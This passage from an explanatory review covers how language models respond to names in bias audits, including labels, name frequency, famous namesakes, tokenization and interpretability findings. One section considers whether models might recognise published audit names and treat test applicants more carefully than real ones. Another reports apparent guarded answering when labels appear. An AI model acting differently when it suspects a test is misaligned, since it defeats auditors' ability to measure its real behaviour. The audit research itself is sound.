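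Qwen 3.7 Max gave profiles with names lower scores than nameless ones, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Auditors who use a nameless profile as a neutral baseline can therefore measure a reaction to the presence of a name as well as to its social meaning.

### Labels, pronouns and affiliations

Stating a person's race or gender removes the need to guess it. Every applicant in a group can have the same label, so the result doesn't depend on whether the auditor chose Jabari or DaQuan. But a label isn't necessarily information equivalent, because a reader who associates Black people with lower incomes can make that assumption from the word "Black" as easily as from a name, just as respondents inferred a country's location from the word "democracy". In their description of the 2023 dataset, Crabtree and colleagues warn that direct statements of race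 may convey even more unintended information than names do, or may give people reasons to respond very differently.

Pronouns are a narrower cue than names. Changing "he" to "she" signals a different gender without suggesting a particular class or generation, and pronouns appear naturally in references and medical notes. But they don't signal race, and a résumé written in the first person may contain no gendered pronouns.

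An applicant's affiliations can signal race or gender realistically, as membership in a society for Black engineers does. Membership also suggests professional commitment, and perhaps political views, so the other applicant needs a comparable affiliation, such as membership in a general engineering society. Even then, the two societies may differ in prestige. Affiliations therefore don't isolate race or gender any better than names do, but they can serve as a second test. If names and affiliations produce the same gap, it is less likely to be due to whatever else each one signals.

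Anthropic compared labels with names in a 2023 study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, which introduced the *DiscrimEval* questions. The researchers asked Claude 2 for yes-or-no decisions about people in 70 kinds of situation, and either stated each person's race and gender or used a name that suggested them. Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-White people unless the prompt told it not to discriminate. The effects were larger when the prompt stated race and gender than when it used names.

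Rozado (2026) ran a similar comparison on 20 newer models in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. The models chose between two people in decisions such as who should get a promotion, a mortgage or a donor organ. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so neither gender had the better qualifications overall.

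The models chose the woman 56.4 per cent of the time when the prompt contained both a name and a gender field, and 54.1 per cent of the time when it contained only a name. When selection was bad for the person, as in a layoff or an eviction, the models chose men only slightly more often, 51.3 per cent of the time. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender, since the models chose the first person listed in 57.2 per cent of the favourable decisions.

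With ethnicity labels, the models chose White candidates slightly less often than others, but the effect was extremely small and disappeared when candidates had names but no labels. The models may treat names from different groups alike, or the names may have barely signalled ethnicity. Rozado drew on the 200 most common first names and surnames for each group, and common names are often poor signals. In Gaddis's New York records, only one of the 15 first names that Black mothers chose most often was more common among Black mothers than White ones. The result for names is hard to interpret without testing how well the models could identify each candidate's ethnicity.

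Researchers worry that labels prompt guarded answers. A person who sees "Race: Black" on a form may realise that the study is about discrimination and try to appear fair. A model might also respond guardedly if its training has taught it to be careful when a prompt mentions race or gender. In both comparisons, labels increased the gaps in favour of the groups that anti-discrimination training is most likely to protect, whereas treating everyone the same would have reduced them. The models may have overcorrected, or the clearer signal may have strengthened a preference that they already had.

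Adding a gender label widened the gap in Rozado's study, even though the label gave the models little new information, since common first names usually make gender clear. This suggests that drawing attention to gender had an effect of its own. It doesn't establish that the models were trying to appear fair, because repeating any fact about a candidate might also give it more weight.

The clearest evidence of guarded answers comes from direct questions. When Abdullah X allowed GPT-5.4 Mini to decline to infer anything from a surname, it always declined. When forced to answer, it gave elite surnames 41 more points for high status than common ones. The evidence that labels make decisions guarded is still indirect, because asking a model what a name suggests is different from asking it to judge a labelled applicant.

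The cue in an audit should therefore match what the deployed system receives. Few résumés state the applicant's gender, but most have a name at the top. Based on Rozado's results, an auditor who used both names and gender labels to test a system that receives only names would have overestimated the advantage for women by more than half.

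## Do models treat common and famous names differently?

Language models treat common and famous names differently from rare ones, though how much depends on the model and the task. In older models, the activations for a rare name changed less with the surrounding sentence than those for a common name. These models also drew on facts about famous people when a prompt mentioned only a first name. In a 2026 study, small models choosing between two names tended to pick the more popular one, but gender affected their choices more.

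### What a model learns from a name's contexts

A model learns about a name from the training passages that contain it. A common name appears in many passages, such as wedding announcements, court reports and football results, so no single one has much influence. A rare name may appear in only a few documents. If most of them are about one person, most of what the model learns about the name will be about that person.

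Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, looked for effects of name rarity in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They labelled each of 3,757 American first names with the race and gender of most people who have it. Much of the models' training text was not public, so they counted how often each name appeared in reconstructions of it. White men's names had the highest median count in every collection of text. In the reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, the median was 13,593 for White men's names, 12,138 for Black men's, 2,142 for White women's and 1,034 for Black women's.

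They then took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name Taylor, such as "I saw Taylor last week", and put each of the other names in its place. For every name, they measured how similar its activations were across the sentences:

self-similarity = average cosine similarity between the name's activations in two different sentences

A self-similarity of 1 means that a name's activations point in the same direction in every sentence. Rarer names had higher self-similarity in all four models, with rank correlations between −0.52 and −0.76 depending on the model and layer. Token count may explain part of this, since tokenizers split rare names more often.

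Wolfe and Caliskan attributed the pattern to overfitting, meaning that the models had fitted rare names too closely to the few contexts where they appeared in the training text. Their main evidence was a second measurement, in which the representations of rare names seemed to change more between the embedding and later layers. But Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code for that measurement. The corrected measurement had no significant relationship with frequency. The self-similarity result still holds, but the overfitting explanation now has much less support.

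The evidence linking rarity to racial bias is also narrow. Wolfe and Caliskan measured whether models' activations for names associated with non-White groups were closer to those for pleasant or unpleasant words. In BERT, rarer names were closer to unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness on the longer of two word lists. On the shorter list, the correlation was −0.02. In the other three models, correlations were close to zero or slightly negative even on the longer list. More exposure could increase gender bias, since BERT associated more common women's names more strongly with family rather than career.

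In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) studied answers instead of activations. They gave BERT multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which words in the wrong options misled it for each of 686 names. For example, wrong options containing "violent" misled the model 183 times out of 5,457 when the person was called Nichelle. Error patterns were only weakly similar among names of similar frequency, but clearly differed by race, gender and token count.

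### Names with famous bearers

In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave models sentences that ended with a first name and recorded the most likely next word. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL when the prompt was "A new report from CNN says that" followed by the name.

| First name | Rank in the 1990 US census | Famous bearer | Bearer's mentions in US news media | Probability of the bearer's surname |
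|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | 15 | Donald Trump | 2,844,894 | 99.0% |
| Hillary | 788 | Hillary Clinton | 373,952 | 91.6% |
| Robert | 3 | Robert Mueller | 322,466 | 82.2% |
| Bernie | 757 | Bernie Sanders | 97,104 | 95.9% |
| Benjamin | 66 | Benjamin Netanyahu | 65,863 | 78.9% |
| Elizabeth | 5 | Elizabeth Warren | 58,370 | 90.1% |
| Marco | 363 | Marco Rubio | 56,224 | 98.1% |
| Richard | 7 | Richard Nixon | 55,911 | 17.3% |

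GPT-2 XL gave "Trump" a probability of 34.1 per cent after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", where a surname is a less reasonable guess than after a mention of CNN. Context could also change which person's surname was most likely. In a sentence about a new biography, the most likely word after "Marco" was "Polo".

The training text also mattered. After the CNN prompt, GPT-2 XL, trained on web pages, completed the names of 62 per cent of the people in a list of news figures, while the original GPT, trained on fiction, completed 7 per cent.

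Fame also affected the longer passages that models wrote. Shwartz and colleagues had each model continue "[name] is a" 50 times per name, removed the name, and trained a classifier to tell the passages for two names apart. For GPT-2 XL, the classifier's average score was 0.55, where guessing would give about 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1. The score was 0.97 for Bernie and 0.92 for Donald. Scores for Virginia and Irma were also high in several models, probably because Virginia is a state and Irma was a much-discussed hurricane.

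This knowledge can lead a model to a wrong answer. *Causal Intervention for Mitigating Name Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a passage describes Hillary as studying law and economics and Lindsey as studying classical piano. Asked who is more likely to become a politician, the model answered "Hillary". It gave the same answer when the researchers swapped the names, so that Lindsey was the law student.

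Shwartz and colleagues used 26 question templates to measure how often swapping names changes a model's answer. A model that relies on the passage should always choose the same role, such as the law student, whoever fills it. After training on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the 2019 model RoBERTa-large changed its choice in 9.8 per cent of all swaps and 34.6 per cent of those involving Hillary. After training on Winogrande, a set of puzzles that often use names generically, it changed its choice in only 2.5 per cent of swaps. Later training can therefore greatly weaken the influence of a name's famous bearer, at least on tasks like these.

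A model's knowledge of a famous person is a fault only when the prompt is about someone else with the same name. An and Rudinger point out that a model should give different answers when asked for the birth years of Adam Smith and Bessie Smith.

### Popularity compared with gender, age and race

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the effect of popularity with those of gender, age and race. They wrote 30 sentences with a blank for a name, such as one about a person who has just turned 45, and asked models which of two names fitted better. In half the rounds, the names had the same gender but came from different decades, the 1980s and the 2010s, and in the other half they came from the same decade but had different genders. All the names were among the 500 most popular American baby names for their gender and decade.

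The study's abstract gives the number of models as six, but its list has only five. Each of those five has 60,000 responses, which accounts for the total of 300,000. The list and the results also name different versions of Llama and Gemma.

The table gives the coefficients, in log-odds, of a regression that predicts whether a model picks the second name. A positive value in the last four columns means the model favoured names with that property, and a negative value under "Order" means it favoured whichever name came first.

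| Model | Order | Male | Older | More popular | White-associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −3.09 | −0.44 | +0.64 | +0.58 | +0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.36 | −0.49 | +0.32 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.91 | −0.25 | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1.56 | −0.58 | +0.34 | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.21 | −0.79 | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.11 |

The order of the names mattered most by far. Phi's value of −3.09 means that, other things being equal, its odds of choosing the first name were e^3.09, or about 22 to 1. Gender came next, with an average of −0.51, followed by age and popularity at about 0.3 each and race at 0.08. Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that all the models lean towards White-associated names, but the values for Llama and Gemma are slightly negative.

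The ranking is rough because popularity is a count of births and gender is a binary label, so their coefficients have no common unit. Many of the sentences describe adults, for example at a 20-year school reunion, for whom an older name is a sensible choice. Even the least popular names were in the top 500, so the study provides little evidence about rare ones. Choosing a name to fit a sentence is also a different task from judging an applicant.

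Two of the audits described earlier suggest that a name's rarity can also affect models' judgements. Matching names on frequency reversed the racial advantage in Wilson and Caliskan's résumé rankings, and one model in Abdullah X's audit scored rare surnames below common ones.

### How a model recognises a name

Interpretability researchers have found a mechanism through which familiarity could change a model's answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

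Some features were active almost only on known items, and others almost only on unknown ones. One responded to LeBron James, and another to the invented player Wilson Brown and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same features also distinguished known from unknown films, cities and songs, so they seem to register familiarity in general.

To test whether the features affect answers, the researchers changed their strength in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model:

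- When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items. It also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player.
- When they strengthened the "known" feature, refusals became slightly less common, and the model invented facts about Wilson Brown.
- When they prevented the model from writing the "unknown" feature into its residual stream, refusals fell sharply.

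The first two interventions added activations about twice as large as the residual stream. They show what the features can do when strongly amplified, which may be more than they do in ordinary use. The third is better evidence that the model normally relies on the "unknown" feature. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the route from name to answer. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads copy facts about the person from there to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The "unknown" feature makes these later heads attend less to the name, so they copy fewer facts.

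Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. By default, Claude declined unfamiliar questions, but "known entity" circuits could override this, sometimes wrongly. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but began to make things up when the researchers added internal signals of familiarity.

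The applicants in a résumé audit are invented, so none should be familiar to the model unless an auditor who pairs first names and surnames at random accidentally produces a famous name, such as Michael Jordan. The model might then use facts about the real Jordan when assessing one applicant in the pair. Both research teams studied factual questions, so it is still unclear how much familiarity affects a hiring decision.

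### Why measures of frequency disagree

Researchers have several ways to measure how common a name is. Birth records count the babies who received it in a given place and period. Voter files count registered adults, and Nayeem and Rafiei took their frequencies from Florida's 2022 file. A name that became popular in the 2010s can therefore rank high in birth records while hardly any voters have it.

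The number of times a name appears in text can differ from the number of people who have it. Hillary was the 788th most common name in the 1990 census, but Hillary Clinton appeared in the news more often than Robert Mueller, whose first name ranked third. Text counts also include uses that don't refer to people, such as Virginia the state. Nicknames add another difference, because a man whom newspapers call Bernie may be Bernard on his birth certificate.

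Different collections of text disagree as well. The table shows the median counts that Wolfe and Caliskan found for two groups of names.

| Collection | Asian women's names | Black women's names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 1,458 | 1,034 |
| BookCorpus (books) | 378 | 578 |
| Wikipedia | 5,660 | 1,566 |
| C4 (web pages) | 32,257 | 16,843 |

Black women's names were more common than Asian women's in the books, but on Wikipedia Asian women's names were 3.6 times as common. An auditor who matched names by how often they appear in one collection could therefore leave a large difference in frequency in another.

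The best name counts for predicting a model's behaviour would come from its own training text, but developers rarely publish that text. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they could not observe how often each name appeared in their models' training data. Even a perfect count would not measure fame. Suppose two names each appear 10,000 times, but one is spread over thousands of people and the other mostly refers to a single senator. A model will have learned very different things about the two names despite their equal frequency.

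### Could Lakisha and Jamal reveal a test?

Lakisha and Jamal appear in the title of Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, and later researchers reused many of the study's names. Models that learn from web text have probably encountered these names in articles about discrimination. If a model recognized a fairness test from such a name, it might treat the applicant more carefully than it would a real one, and the audit would underestimate the model's bias. None of the audits described so far tested this directly.

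A single name would be weak evidence of a test. By Bayes' rule:

odds of a test, given the name = odds of a test beforehand × (name's share of test prompts / name's share of real prompts)

If one hiring prompt in 1,000 comes from an audit, and the name Lakisha is 50 times as common in audits as among real applicants, then a prompt with that name has just under a 5 per cent chance of coming from an audit. A prompt that showed Emily and Lakisha side by side with identical résumés would be much stronger evidence of an audit.

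A reaction to these names would be hard to interpret, as results from older models show. Shwartz and colleagues scored the passages that models wrote about each name for negative sentiment. In one setting, TransformerXL, a model trained on Wikipedia, wrote more negative passages about Lakisha than about any other name, with a score of 0.325 against an average of 0.102. This could reflect racial bias, the name's rarity or its appearance in texts about discrimination. Jamal also has a famous namesake, the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who was among the most discussed people in the American news in 2018.

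An auditor could test for recognition by comparing the published names with new ones that match them on perceived race, class and frequency. If a model favoured Black applicants only under the published names, it would probably be reacting to the names' history in research. The audit of fourteen hiring models by Gao and colleagues does not allow this comparison, because all its names came from two published experiments. Asking a model whether it recognises the names would not be enough, because it could recognise them without this affecting its decisions.

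## Does it matter how a name is split into tokens?

Splitting a name into several tokens changes how a model processes it, but the evidence so far does not show that the split alone biases decisions about people. Tokenizers keep White-associated names whole more often than Black- and Hispanic-associated ones, and men's names more often than women's, even among names of similar frequency and length. In a 2026 study, whole and split names produced different activations, but in two of the four tasks the average difference had reversed just before the models answered.

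### How a tokenizer keeps some names whole

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from frequent strings. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The procedure starts with a large collection of text cut into bytes, which in English are single letters and punctuation marks. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, adds this to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so it always splits a given word the same way.

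Suppose the text contains the name Emily many times. The merges might produce "Emi" and "ly", and later join these into "Emily". For the rarer spelling Emilee, they might produce only "Emi" and "lee". If those two pieces seldom occur side by side, the vocabulary fills up before the procedure merges them, and the tokenizer will always split Emilee in two. The model then learns an embedding for Emily, but for Emilee it has to start from the embeddings of "Emi" and "lee", which it also uses for other words.

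Tokenizers differ in which names they keep whole. In An and Rudinger's example, BERT's tokenizer keeps Nancy whole, while GPT-2's splits it into "N" and "ancy". BERT's tokenizer uses a related method called WordPiece. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* that WordPiece favours pairs whose parts occur together unusually often given how common each part is.

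Capital letters and spaces also matter, because many tokenizers treat a name after a space as a different string from the same name at the start of a text. Nayeem and Rafiei tested eight such forms of each name on their list. The GPT-5 tokenizer kept 13,575 names whole in at least one form, but only 6,769 when the name was capitalised and followed a space, the usual form in a sentence.

### How a model reassembles a split name

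Neither "Emi" nor "lee" identifies the name Emilee on its own. Attention heads in these models cannot use later positions, so the model can only combine the two pieces at "lee".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama 2 7B combines a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word. They gave the model passages ending in a word of several tokens, saved the activations at the word's last token, and inserted them into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, out of 32, the model wrote out the full word in 64 per cent of cases. For 22.6 per cent of the words, it failed with activations from every layer.

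Kaplan and colleagues describe two steps by which a model combines the pieces of a word. In the first few layers, attention heads at the last token attend strongly to the earlier pieces and gather information from them. Feed-forward layers then add a representation of the whole word. To test the second step, the researchers artificially split country names and asked the model for the capitals. It answered 88 per cent correctly. When they removed the feed-forward updates that matched the country's name, accuracy fell to 41 per cent. Removing the same number of random updates reduced it only to 74 per cent.

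Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to locate these steps more precisely in twelve models. They split words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole, then measured how similar the last piece's activations near the end of the network were to the whole word's. A similarity of 1 means that the activations point in the same direction. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

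The words in such pairs share their last piece, so only the first piece can distinguish them. When the researchers copied the attention output at the last piece from a successful run into a failed one, the model began to represent the word from the successful run. Copying it in the second layer alone covered 53 per cent of the distance, on average. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models.

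Words with more tokens took more layers to assemble. Llama 2 7B had mostly assembled two-token words after about three layers and six-token words after about seven. Models that encode position the way GPT-2 does needed 5 to 10 layers even for short words.

If a model fails to combine a word's tokens into the whole word, its next prediction can change. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted ordinary continuations such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

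Their method needs a whole-word version for comparison, so they could not test words that a tokenizer always splits, such as, in their example, proper names. It is therefore still uncertain how reliably models assemble names like Emilee, although Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that models sometimes fail with naturally split words.

### Separating token count from race and gender

An and Rudinger ran the first controlled experiment on whether token count affects a model's answers independently of race and gender. They sorted 686 first names into 24 subgroups, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups, two genders, and one, two or three tokens in BERT's tokenizer. Most subgroups had 30 names, but only 7 Asian men's names and 19 Asian women's names with three tokens met their criteria.

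The researchers gave each name an error profile of 736 numbers, which recorded how often wrong options containing each of 736 words misled BERT. They then compared the subgroups two at a time:

1. Pick three names at random from each subgroup and average their profiles to get a centre for that subgroup.
2. Assign every name in the two subgroups to the nearer centre.
3. Calculate how often this gives the right subgroup. A result near 50 per cent means that the profiles are hard to tell apart.
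4. Shuffle the names between the subgroups and repeat, 10,000 times in all, to see how often chance produces a higher accuracy.

Accuracy was close to 100 per cent for almost all pairs of subgroups. The method perfectly separated single-token Black women's names from single-token White women's names, so token count cannot explain that difference. It also separated names with different token counts within the same race and gender, so both race and token count mattered. One exception was single-token Asian names, where men's and women's profiles were indistinguishable.

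The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker. Those models use a different tokenizer, and the researchers found few single-token names for some groups, including 12 for Black women and 8 for Hispanic women.

High accuracy shows that the profiles differ consistently, but not that the differences are large or disadvantage anyone. Frequency could also explain part of the result for token count, because An and Rudinger did not match the subgroups on frequency, and single-token names were generally more common in the training text. Names of two and three tokens had similar frequencies, so frequency is less likely to explain differences between those groups.

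The researchers also tried to remove the differences through counterfactual data augmentation. They copied the training questions with names drawn evenly from the subgroups, which made the training set 16 times larger, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. This barely helped, and the subgroups remained easy to separate. Names from each subgroup appeared equally often during fine-tuning, so much of the difference probably came from BERT's earlier training on general text.

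### Which names get a token of their own

In September 2026, Nayeem and Rafiei studied this question in current models with a method they call NameTrace. They collected 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter file, and checked how the tokenizers of 12 models split them. Some models share a tokenizer, so there were only eight distinct patterns of splitting. Only 23,095 names (under 5 per cent) were single tokens in at least one model's tokenizer, and 4,052 were single tokens in all 12.

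To compare groups, the researchers kept 7,469 names that belonged to at least 100 people and were strongly associated with one race and one gender. The table gives the share of these names that tokenizers do not split.

| Names associated with | Number of names | Whole in at least one tokenizer | Whole in all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
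| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

With men and women combined, at least one tokenizer kept 47.2 per cent of White-associated names whole, but only 17.6 per cent of Black-associated ones. All twelve tokenizers kept about 210 White men's names whole, but only 12 Black women's names. Circuit researchers who use only single-token names are therefore also selecting by race and gender, even if they don't intend to.

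Frequency and length account for some of the difference. Nayeem and Rafiei used logistic regression to estimate the odds that at least one tokenizer keeps a name whole. These odds are the probability that this happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The table shows how much each property multiplies these odds when the others stay the same.

| Property | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Frequency (log scale) higher by one standard deviation | 2.94 |
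| Length greater by one standard deviation | 0.51 |
| Asian-associated instead of White-associated | 1.55 |
| Hispanic-associated instead of White-associated | 0.47 |
| Black-associated instead of White-associated | 0.42 |
| Male-associated instead of female-associated | 3.36 |

For example, if a White-associated name has a 50 per cent chance of being a single token (odds of 1), a Black-associated name of the same gender, frequency and length has odds of 0.42, or about a 30 per cent chance (0.42 / 1.42).

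The regression measures how common a name is by how many people have it, not by how often it appears in text. White men's names were the most common in every text collection Wolfe and Caliskan examined, so the remaining differences may partly reflect whom people write about. Whatever the cause, an auditor who compares typical White-associated and Black-associated names will often be comparing names that are single tokens with names that are split into several.

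A name can be embedded differently in different models even when every tokenizer keeps it whole. Nayeem and Rafiei compared the embeddings of 7,460 such names in 17 open models, measuring how far the same names are close together in both models of a pair. The average similarity was 0.69 between models from the same family and 0.54 between models from different families.

### Matching whole names with split names

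To see whether whole and split names lead to different activations, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair was a single token in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, while all three models' tokenizers split the other into two or three tokens. Both names were associated with the same race and gender. The researchers ranked the possible pairs by a match score, where lower is better:

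match score = |difference in log frequency| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in race share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

The race share is the proportion of a name's bearers who belong to its main racial group, and the gender share works the same way. Suppose one name has 1,000 bearers and five letters, and the other has 800 bearers and six letters. With natural logarithms, the difference in bearers adds 0.22 to the score and the difference in length adds 0.25. Race shares of 0.80 and 0.76 add another 0.06. If the names have equal gender shares and the same first letter, the total is 0.53.

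The researchers took the 25 best pairs from each of eight groups, using no name twice. They set up their measurements on half the pairs and tested them on the other half.

In each test, the model read a short file about an applicant or patient, followed by "In one adjective, [name] seems". The files covered fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and lending, with strong, borderline or weak evidence. Instead of waiting for the model's answer, the researchers used the activations at an intermediate layer to calculate how probable each of a fixed set of adjectives was at that stage. They gave each adjective a weight between −5 and 5, based on a database of word sentiment, and combined the two:

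score = sum over the adjectives of P(adjective) × weight

For fellowships, the weight is 5.00 for "excellent", 0.94 for "promising" and −3.13 for "lacking". If these were the only adjectives and had probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the score would be 1.50 + 0.47 − 0.63 = 1.34. For patients, the researchers reversed the signs so that a higher score means greater concern. "Worried" has a weight of 4.06 and "healthy" has −2.88.

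The quantity of interest is the gap within a pair:

gap = score with the single-token name − score with the split name

The table shows the gaps for the test pairs. The last column applies the same score to the model's final logits, which are used to select the next word.

| Task | Average of three models | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Average at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship: promise | +0.131 | +0.366 | +0.026 | +0.001 | −0.027 |
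| Hiring: competence | +0.072 | +0.200 | +0.013 | +0.004 | −0.100 |
| Medical assessment: concern | +0.059 | +0.170 | +0.004 | +0.004 | −0.213 |
| Lending: trustworthiness | +0.051 | +0.154 | +0.002 | −0.003 | +0.081 |

All four averages at the intermediate layers are statistically distinguishable from zero, but Qwen accounts for more than 90% of each. Llama's gaps are positive but much smaller. Ministral has no clear gap for fellowships and a slightly negative one for lending. The range of scores differs between models, so Qwen's larger gaps do not necessarily mean that the split affects its decisions more. Without the weights, the average shift in probability towards the favourable adjectives, or towards concern for patients, was between 2 and 3 percentage points.

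The average gap was positive in all eight groups of names, and for every task it was largest among Black-associated names. These gaps are between whole and split names within a group, but they could contribute to a racial gap. Suppose half the White-associated names in an audit are single tokens, compared with a fifth of the Black-associated names. If single-token names score 0.131 higher, this imbalance alone would raise the White-associated average relative to the Black-associated average by (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.131, or about 0.04.

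The result also depends on which layer the researchers measure. They extended the test to eight models, with a new list of adjectives and newly chosen layers. Of the 32 gaps, 23 were positive, 20 of them clearly so. Qwen's lending gap was +0.154 at layer 18 in the earlier test, but −0.070 at layer 30 in this one, which was not clearly different from zero.

Later training can change the gaps even when the tokenizer stays the same. In a separate comparison, the gap for medical concern was +1.539 in the version of Qwen without assistant training and −0.056 in the trained version. The researchers chose a different layer for each version, so the difference may not be entirely due to training.

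### Does the difference reach the decision?

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the activations they had measured could influence a later choice. They compared a model's activations for favourable and unfavourable adjectives to find a direction that separates the two. In another 200 matched pairs, they added this direction to the activations of the single-token name and subtracted it from those of the split name. They then made the model choose one of the two people, for example for a fellowship. They also reversed the edit and measured how much the choice probabilities differed between the two versions.

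The difference was 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama and 0.094 in Ministral. The choice moved the expected way for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama, and for 195 in Ministral. In Qwen and Llama, the effect was larger than that of random directions, directions from unrelated tasks or directions built from shuffled adjectives. In Ministral, it was clearly larger only when the researchers edited an earlier layer.

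The experiment shows that the models can use this direction when choosing between people. Because the researchers added the difference themselves, it does not show that splitting a name changes the choice. They compared one edit with its reverse, so the results do not show which person the model would have chosen without an edit.

In the output scores, which are a more direct indication of what the models would do, the fellowship gap was close to zero and the hiring and medical gaps had changed sign. Only the lending gap was still positive. For hiring, the models now leaned, on average, towards more favourable adjectives for applicants with split names than for those with single-token names. An internal difference therefore does not establish a biased decision, and a researcher who looked only at the intermediate layers would have predicted the wrong direction for hiring.

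### Separating the split from a name's history

Each NameTrace pair compares two different names, so something other than the split may cause the gaps. The researchers matched names by how many people have them but could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training data. If two names have the same number of bearers but only one is a single token, that name was probably more common in text.

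Subtracting the average gap in the set-up half of the pairs from the gap in the test half reduced the fellowship gap from 0.131 to 0.004 and the lending gap from 0.051 to 0.014. The gaps therefore do not come from a few unusual names. But the researchers built both halves in the same way, so a hidden difference in training exposure would appear in both.

Lesci and colleagues separated the effect of a string having its own token from the effect of its frequency. Byte-pair encoding adds strings to the vocabulary in order and stops at an arbitrary size, such as 32,000. Strings just before and just after the cutoff have similar frequencies, but only those before it get their own token. The researchers trained models of various sizes and compared the probabilities they gave to strings on either side. Having its own token made a string up to 17 times as probable in small models and about 2.7 times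 in models with 850 million parameters.

This finding matters most when a model has to produce a name, for example to fill a blank in a sentence. In a résumé audit, the name is part of the input, and the effect could be quite different. The closest experiment on identity words concerns neopronouns such as "xe". Tokenizers split several forms of these pronouns. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, gave the pronouns their own tokens before fine-tuning small models. The models then used them correctly up to 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent after fine-tuning with the ordinary tokenizer.

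Another approach is to give a model the same text split into tokens in different ways, which keeps the meaning and history of the words the same. Kaplan and colleagues did this with questions about capital cities. Llama 2 answered 95 per cent correctly when the country's name was whole and 88 per cent when they split it.

Zheng and colleagues split entire prompts into tokens at random across 20 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4 per cent of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7 per cent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1 per cent. Splitting a single name is a much smaller change, so its average effect on tasks like these is probably small. However, all three models had been trained as assistants, and models without that training often produced misspelled nonsense when prompts were split into single characters.

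The results are also less reassuring outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages. Performance fell by an average of 23.8 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4 per cent in Qwen3 8B and 9.9 per cent in Gemma 3 12B. It fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. Even in English, models were more likely to fail on questions whose ordinary text had more tokens per word. Models might have similar trouble with names that are split into many tokens, but the study did not test names separately.

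An auditor could apply the same method to a résumé by giving the model Emily first as a single token and then as "Emi" and "ly". The name's social meaning and frequency could not explain a different decision, since the name is the same. The difference might still overstate the effect of ordinary splitting, because Emily would have appeared in training almost always as one token, while Emilee would have been split in two throughout.

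## Are names really interchangeable in circuit experiments?

In the IOI task, names are interchangeable enough that GPT-2 small prefers the right one about 99 per cent of the time. However, the known circuits do not account for most of the remaining errors, some of which depend on the object in the sentence or on how the model processes the right name. No study seems to have compared IOI circuits for names that differ in gender, ethnicity, frequency or number of tokens.

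### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

A circuit that always gave the right answer would agree with GPT-2 small on about 99 per cent of IOI sentences but explain none of the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately for right and wrong answers. They generated 100,000 sentences, and in 884 of them the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. They then checked whether four circuits chose the same name as the full model on these 884 errors and on 10,000 of the correct answers.

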